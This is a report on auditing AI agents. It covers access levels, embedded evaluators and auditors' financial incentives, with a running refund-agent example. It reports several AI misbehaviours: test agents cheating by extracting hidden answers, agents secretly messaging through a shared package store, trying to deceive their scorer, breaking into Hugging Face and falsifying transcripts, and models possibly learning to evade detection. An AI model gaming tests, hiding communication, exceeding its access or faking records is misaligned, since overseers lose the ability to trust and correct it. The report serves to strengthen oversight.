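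Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the protocol to an agent that compares invoices with orders and deliveries. In one version, an internal audit team checks this agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's ordinary logs. They assume that the first agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have causes the second agent shares. The second agent then catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. If the internal team reports 60% of what it catches, the audit reveals 5.9% of the missed faults. The audit finds none of the faults an operator has erased from the logs.

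The paper also compares ways to improve the audit. Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family and tamper-evident logs raises the figure for the hardest faults to 8.9%. Keeping the internal team but giving it different AI, a rule-based checker and evidence from secure hardware raises it to 51.6%. This challenges the common view that an outside audit is always better than an internal one.

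However, these numbers come from assumptions, not from a real audit. With other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the model, so a buyer should read all three numbers and not just the overall grade. The model also doesn't count false alarms, so it favours audits that flag too much. It is most useful for finding questions to ask. For example, the refund agent's testing firm gets a 2 for control because the vendor pays it, but if it scored the emails with a model related to Model A, its audit gets 0 overall. The invented record above should name the scoring model, but it doesn't.

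### What vendors publish

The AI Agent Index is still the best evidence on what vendors disclose. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and chose 30 that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and had many users or an important company behind them. These were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent but did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of them sent substantive comments.

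Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of these entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

Most vendors disclosed no internal safety results, and the Index documents outside tests of only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Nine agents had published capability scores, but only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than its model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the Index's lead author says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

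The Index excludes products made for a single field, such as specialised refund agents, and smaller vendors may disclose more or less than those it covers. It also describes the market at the end of 2025, before UiPath and others announced AIUC-1 certificates. But a certificate would fill few of the gaps unless the vendor also published the results behind it.

### Public and confidential records

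Vendors have some good reasons for keeping records confidential. A list of successful attacks would help fraudsters, especially since attacks that work on one model often work on others. If the test emails became public, a vendor could adjust its agent to pass those specific tests, and later results would mean less. The system prompt may contain valuable know-how, and the logs contain shoppers' emails. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that stronger evidence means storing more personal data for longer, and suggest protecting only the records on which the auditor's conclusions rest.

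But secrecy makes comparison difficult. A shop choosing among three refund agents may have to sign three confidentiality agreements and then find that each auditor counted failures differently. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because shoppers, journalists and researchers can't check whether a vendor fixed the problems its auditor found. And if a vendor withholds bad results, outsiders can't distinguish it from one that never ran a test.

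The vendor can resolve most of these conflicts by publishing part of the record. None of the reasons for secrecy applies to the agent's version, the criteria, the number of tests and failures, how much effort the attackers made, who the auditor was and who paid them, or the expiry date. The prompt, the test emails and the logs can stay in a confidential annex for customers and regulators. AIUC similarly suggests using the same evidence to prepare different levels of detail for different readers. *Audit Cards* recommends redacting sensitive passages, although a vendor that controls the redactions could also hide bad results.

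The vendor can publish a hash of the full report along with the summary. If a dispute reaches court two years later, the judge can use the hash to confirm that the vendor has handed over the original report. The vendor can publish the number of successful attacks at once and, rather than keep the methods secret permanently, describe them after it has repaired the agent, as software companies commonly do with security flaws.

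## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor's evaluation record can include only what the auditee lets the auditor find out. A tester who emails the refund agent as a shopper could discover that it refunds coats returned two months late. The tester would need the agent's prompt and logs to learn why, and the vendor's incident reports or a frank conversation with an engineer to learn whether the vendor already knew.

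### Kinds of access

The table starts with access that anyone can have and ends with access that companies rarely give.

| Access | What an auditor of the refund agent could do | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Send emails as a shopper | The agent makes certain mistakes | How often it makes them with real shoppers |
| Logs | Reconstruct last quarter's refunds | What the agent did in real use, if the logs are complete | How it would handle a new kind of attack |
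| Prompts, settings and code | Compare the tested agent with the live one | Whether the test results apply to the agent on sale | Whether the settings will stay the same |
| Versions without safeguards | Switch off the filter that screens receipts and repeat the attacks | How much damage is possible if the filter fails | How often attackers get past the filter |
| Model internals | Look for signs that the model recognises tests | Whether the model's internal activity fits the reasons it gives | How the company uses the model |
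| Staff and internal documents | Ask who approved a change, and read the complaints | Whether staff follow the rules, and what the company knew | Problems that nobody at the company has noticed |

Auditors with deeper access still need the simpler kinds. An auditor who had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but no payment records could not say how many late refunds the agent paid last month.

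When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited chain of thought. This access was through an API, the connection by which other software uses a model. METR estimated the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by the hours a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and a tester who saw only the scores could not have told such cheating from legitimate success.

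OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour its monitoring had caught inside the company. METR found this reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But a later model that seems to misbehave less often may only have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testing a model before release cannot rule this out, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

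Developers also use models internally long before selling them, so a test of the finished product can come too late. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audit reports can both be truthful even though the auditors had very different access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not it is favourable, so an auditor could state with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

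| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
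| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; test logs, incident records and safety documents; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
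| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They compare AAL-4 to verifying arms-control treaties.

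The levels are meant for developers, but an auditor could apply the same idea to the refund agent. Three weeks of tests that found no way past the $500 limit would be roughly AAL-1. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the vendor's tests, read the approvals for recent releases, and confirm that the live agent was the one tested.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. $300,000 is the cost of 7,500 wrong refunds at $40 each. An audit of one refund agent should be cheaper, because the agent has far fewer uses to test than a leading model, but it would still be a noticeable expense for a small vendor. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year and the higher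 levels in 2027 at the earliest.

They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one. The refund agent's vendor might show the auditor its standard agent while running a custom version with a $20,000 limit for a furniture chain.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, an AI safety group, and the third was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and was working on contract for METR. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

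The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a string of data, called a "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there.

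The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts (the records of their actions and reasoning) and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its planned fixes. The researchers could therefore establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not which part of their training had led to the behaviour or whether the fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

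OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on site. The researchers questioned how the company had assembled the data, and it invited them back. After they pointed out gaps in a second report, it invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Over the six days, they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. Their report would have been much weaker if they had accepted the first set of data.

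The transcripts were so long that METR's researchers had AI agents read most of them, although these agents often made mistakes. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depended on the company for evidence and for free API credits, of which it estimates it used about $400,000 worth.

Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. An auditor of the refund agent would have the same problem if the agent could edit its own log.

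OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its editing. It stands by its findings, but investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism of that company.

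### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had much less access for a review it published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its comments did not change the conclusions.

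Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is a poor guide to the risk from later models because models' abilities are improving quickly.

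The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they had only the report, they could judge how well its evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but they could not test the monitoring themselves, check whether the examples were typical, or tell whether Anthropic had included all the relevant evidence.

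### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic offered broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Outsiders with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

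OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

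| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad access to internal tools | Selected models, records and documents, which differ by assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information |
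| Openness about redaction | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether it mattered to the findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over publication. This is a real change from June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September call for time to fix problems before a report appears. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a way around a safeguard, but a long one could keep customers from learning about a problem while they are still exposed to it.

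Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them.

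Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI employees, but they can't publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish that only after finding the gap in the records or getting OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo says it can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

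In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak freely only with approved employees. She says staff help outsiders notice what they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

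Even without a veto, redaction can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

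The private evidence also differed from Anthropic's public account. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in its public risk report but conceded in the private version that it might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers now know that the public figure was less certain than it looked, but they can't repeat METR's calculation.

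### Why developers limit access

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help people misuse its models, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company said its redactions to METR's November assessment protected information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also works with OpenAI, so a careless disclosure could reach a direct rival. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law may restrict access to some data, and that export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information.

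Giving auditors access also burdens the developer. Its engineers have to find records and answer questions, often during an incident, when they have the least time. The $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation covered only computing, and the investigators spent six days on site.

Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, it can appoint a "clean team" to read the other's confidential files and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, including work on the developer's premises, monitored devices and penalties for leaks. Embedded evaluators already work partly this way.

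Secure hardware can protect the developer's and the evaluator's secrets by running encrypted tests on an encrypted model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in one such arrangement. Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Secure hardware also can't replace an interview with an engineer who is worried about a product.

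Few auditors dispute that a developer should be able to remove trade secrets from a report. METR considers this reasonable and says OpenAI's review of its June evaluation did not change METR's conclusions. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. A narrower agreement could let the developer remove details of a training method but not the auditor's opinion of the risk.

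The cost argument has some force against fully investigating every incident, but a quick, narrow investigation can still establish basic facts. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"). They also propose independent mediators for disputes over access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) points out that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings.

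### What the refund agent's vendor can show its auditor

Leading developers can choose to show auditors their files. The refund agent's vendor rents its model from another company, so it can show auditors its own files but not that company's.

| The auditor's question | What the vendor can show | What the vendor usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Which model handled this refund? | The version it requested and the developer's reply | Proof that the developer ran that version |
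| Why did the agent pay? | The email, the prompt, the tool calls and the payment | The model's full reasoning, if the developer withholds it |
| What happens if the safeguards fail? | A test copy with the vendor's own filters switched off | A version without the developer's safeguards |
| Has the model misbehaved elsewhere? | Incidents among the vendor's own customers | The developer's internal incident records |
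| How does the developer test updates? | Published documents and any reports the developer shares | The raw results and the staff who produced them |

METR got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning, because OpenAI agreed to provide them. A vendor that builds its agent on a developer's API doesn't normally receive either, so it can't pass them on to its auditor. It also can't authorise the auditor to interview the developer's engineers.

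The vendor could avoid some of these limits by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Its auditor could then examine the model's internals and confirm that the version never changes. But downloading the weights doesn't reveal the training data or the developer's record of past incidents.

Under a three-way agreement, the developer could also give confidential test results directly to the auditor without showing them to the vendor. The auditor could then state whether the results supported the vendor's claims. A small vendor probably couldn't persuade a large developer to do this for one refund agent. It would be more practical for the developer to commission one audit of its update process and share the result with all its customers.

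Published evaluations of the model are less useful to auditors than their titles may suggest. METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks, such as models evading their developer's control, so they don't show whether a model can apply a 30-day return policy.

The vendor's auditor can still learn a lot without the developer's help, because most of the evidence about wrong refunds is in the emails, tool calls and payment records. The auditor can run the same attacks with the vendor's receipt filter on and then off. If 9 of 4,000 attacks succeed with the filter on and 400 succeed with it off, the agent's safety depends heavily on the filter, and the vendor should not change it without a retest.

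The auditor's opinion should distinguish between what the vendor controls and what the vendor takes on trust. For the refund agent, the auditor could report the test results for the 10 June model version and state that they saw no evidence of how the developer tests its updates.

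## Who pays the auditor and what that does to the findings

An auditor with access to every log can still write a lenient report. The refund agent's vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire it again the next year. The shops that rely on the report have no part in these decisions.

### How a vendor can shop for leniency

A vendor can shop for a favourable audit without bribing anyone. Before signing a contract, it can ask three audit firms how they would treat two unapproved prompt changes in a sample of 25. Perhaps two firms would qualify their opinion, and the third would list the exceptions but still give a clean one. All three answers may be honest judgements, but the vendor will prefer the third firm. Suppose each firm has an independent 30% chance of passing an agent that ought to fail. If the vendor can learn all three verdicts before it chooses, it has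 a 66% chance of finding at least one pass.

Audit firms also learn which reports bring in work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that a reputation for leniency helps a firm keep its clients and win new ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards results that please the client can be unconscious as well as conscious. For example, an auditor who has worked with the vendor's engineers for four years may sincerely find their explanations convincing.

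Buyers could stop vendors from hiring lenient auditors by rejecting those auditors' reports, but they can't easily tell which auditors are lenient. Careful and careless firms can issue the same clean opinion in the same standard wording. Buyers also learn little from experience, because a well-audited agent sometimes fails and a badly audited one may run for years without a visible loss. Some buyers only want a document for their files. If a thorough audit costs $60,000, a superficial one costs $10,000 and both win the same contracts, the vendor saves $50,000 by choosing the superficial one. Careful firms then lose clients or start doing less thorough audits.

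### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem with the refund agent and expects to lose the client by reporting it. Let *V* be the value of keeping the client, *L* the auditor's loss if a false report comes to light, and *p* the chance that it does. An auditor who cares only about money reports truthfully when

*pL* > *V*.

If the client brings in a profit of $75,000 a year and would stay for four years, *V*, the value of keeping the client, is $300,000. If exposure would cost the auditor $5 million in damages and lost business, honesty is more profitable when *p*, the chance of exposure, is above 300,000 / 5,000,000, or 6%.

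A false report comes to light only if somebody notices the agent's errors, somebody asks how the auditor missed them, and the answer is in the auditor's files. If the chances of these steps are 30%, 40% and 40%, the chance of exposure, *p*, is only 4.8%. The auditor's expected loss is then $240,000, which is less than the client is worth to it.

An auditor also can't lose more than its assets and reputation are worth. A new firm with $200,000 in assets and no reputation can't lose $5 million, so even if it were sure to be exposed, it would lose less than *V*. The temptation to be lenient is greater than the client's value if leniency attracts more clients or if the auditor saves money by skipping tests. It is smaller if the vendor would keep an honest auditor anyway, perhaps because it wants to fix its agent or because few other firms can do the work.

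Many auditors would report the problem even when it costs them money. But buyers can't tell which ones would, so when *pL* is far below *V*, they have to rely heavily on the auditor's honesty.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

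The plants chose and paid their auditors, and nobody routinely checked the readings. There were strict rules: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average plant paid about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

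Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 2009 and 2010 at about half of 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. That half was chosen at random, and the other plants kept the existing system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 for each audit |
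| Rechecks | None that the auditors expected | Unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor did. The colleges never audited this class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. Late in the second year, they also rechecked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

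Under the usual system, auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the rechecks found only 19%. A reading slightly below the limit satisfies the law without looking suspiciously good. The rechecks would have shown the same cluster if plants had been aiming for the limit to save money, an explanation Duflo and colleagues considered.

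The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more honestly when their incentives changed. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

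About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Plants with moderate violations probably cut less because they had less to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system also account for part of the difference, and the estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

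The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The bonus probably helped, since reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer. Around 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year, so even an honest audit system missed many plants.

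Audits of AI agents most resemble the plant audits in the auditor's motives. The vendor of the refund agent chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants did, and a buyer, like the regulator, can't see whether the auditor ran the tests. A failure rate is also like a pollutant reading in that somebody else can measure it again.

But a refund agent's model can change in the ten days before a recheck, and its outputs are partly random. If an auditor reports 3 wrong payments in 1,000 tests and a second tester finds 8, the difference could easily be chance. If the second tester finds 60 using the same version and similar tests, the auditor should have to explain the difference. Auditors of agents also make judgements that can't be checked by measuring again, such as whether an exception is material. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut down a plant,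 whereas most software buyers can only refuse to buy.

Reputation may discipline auditors better in AI than it did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues expect it to be more effective in markets with a few large firms, which have more to lose. But they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets need supervision to keep reports reliable.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, were large and well known, but their ratings still failed badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages and other debts into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Investors relied on the ratings because they couldn't examine thousands of loans themselves, and many securities with top ratings later lost most of their value.

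Lenny Zeltser's criticism of AIUC, which both certifies and insures agents, draws on this history. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate the effect of payment from ordinary forecasting mistakes. One of them, Griffin and Tang (2011), compared two teams at one agency that judged collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt sold to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had better judgement available than its published ratings reflected.

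Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, using ratings of the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the incentive condition predicts when *V* rises. The evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned companies to agencies at random. Rating agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake they could have made whoever paid them.

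In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that companies would pay for ratings upfront. Upfront fees make it more expensive to shop for a favorable rating, because a company that dislikes a rating has already paid for it. The refund agent's vendor would similarly be more reluctant to commission three audits if it owed the full fee for each. But it would still choose the auditor, so a firm known for leniency would keep its advantage.

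### The allegations against Delve

The SOC 2 market has its own dispute over rubber-stamping, involving Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company was valued at $300 million. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions in advance and relying on audit firms that signed them without real checks. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who claims to work for a former Delve client and to have investigated with people from other clients.

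DeepDelver's allegations rest mainly on a set of draft reports that became public through a spreadsheet in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts, 259 of them for Type 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494. All 259 Type 2 drafts contained the same test procedures and results, including a conclusion with the same missing word. In every one, the auditor supposedly couldn't test four controls because the relevant events, such as a security incident, a change in important staff roles or the loss of a customer, had never happened. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own system.

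DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied invented board minutes and marked employees as having finished training they never did. The article describes a sale in which Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test included, after the client mentioned a competitor. According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff said none of its clients had ever failed an audit.

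Delve's chief executive told clients in an email, which DeepDelver reproduces, that the accusations were false and their audit reports were valid. He said a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error. Delve later said it was not an auditor and had "never signed an audit report", according to a timeline published by Infinity Compliance. Inc. reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that on 3 April the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor and said the claims mixed fabrications with data taken out of context.

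Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to a Mexican university's (UDLAP) summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The chief executive admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

Delve accepts that draft reports became public, and it has parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. Several clients have announced that they are moving to competitors. The offer of repeat audits comes close to an admission that some earlier audits were inadequate, but it doesn't confirm that Delve invented evidence or wrote the auditors' final conclusions.

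Shared wording in the descriptions of clients' systems proves little, because companies often start from templates. The identical test results are harder to explain, since it is unlikely that none of the 259 companies lost a customer during the period. But these were drafts, and an auditor could have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing. Investigators could find out by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* reports that the AICPA promised to act against its members if the auditors involved proved to be unlicensed or to have broken professional standards.

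DeepDelver's account of buyers comes from one anonymous company. Quite a few large customers ticked a box without ever opening the company's SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the company lost some sales because it couldn't give good answers. If this is typical, a bad audit carries a commercial risk, but the client bears most of it and the auditor may never hear about the lost sales.

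Software companies that match clients with auditors can give auditors a stronger incentive to be lenient, whether or not the accusations against Delve are true. Suppose such a company sends an auditor 250 clients a year, each worth $2,000 in profit. An auditor who upsets the company risks losing all of them, and with them $2.5 million in profit over five years. If a false report would still cost the auditor $5 million when exposed, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 50%.

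### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

AI evaluators today get most of their money from philanthropy and developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. The alternative sources they list are insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes fields, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend a particular model or estimate the costs, because they consider the evidence too limited. The table lists other changes that could make auditors more honest.

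| Remedy | How it changes the auditor's incentive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An honest report no longer loses the client | Somebody needs the power to assign auditors, and some will know little about the product |
| Pooled flat fees | The vendor can't tie payment to the findings | Vendors pay a levy, and a flat fee may be too low for complicated agents |
| Compulsory rotation | Each client is worth fewer years of fees | Every new auditor has to learn the system |
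| Rechecks | Exposure becomes more likely | Somebody pays for a second test of some agents |
| Liability to buyers | Exposure costs more | Auditors charge more and word their opinions more cautiously |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a covered risk | Premiums rise, and the insurer may ignore risks it doesn't cover |
| Payment by buyers | The payer wants to know the truth | Each buyer would rather let the others pay |
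| Payment by the state | The auditor doesn't need the vendor's approval | Taxpayers or vendors fund it, and the state has to find the expertise |

Rotation is the weakest of these remedies if vendors still choose the next auditor. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, yet auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. A lenient firm that has to leave one client can still attract others. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of public companies' auditors, but Congress didn't include it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

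Rechecks look cheap by comparison. If a recheck catches a false report half the time and nothing else exposes false reports, rechecking 12% of audits gives a 6% chance of exposure. In the earlier example, that is the point at which the expected loss from a false report equals the $300,000 that the client is worth. Rechecking 20% raises the chance to 10% and the expected loss to $500,000. At $20,000 per recheck, this would add an average of $4,000 to the cost of an audit. The vendor would have to keep the audited version of its agent available, which it can do only while the model's developer still offers that model.

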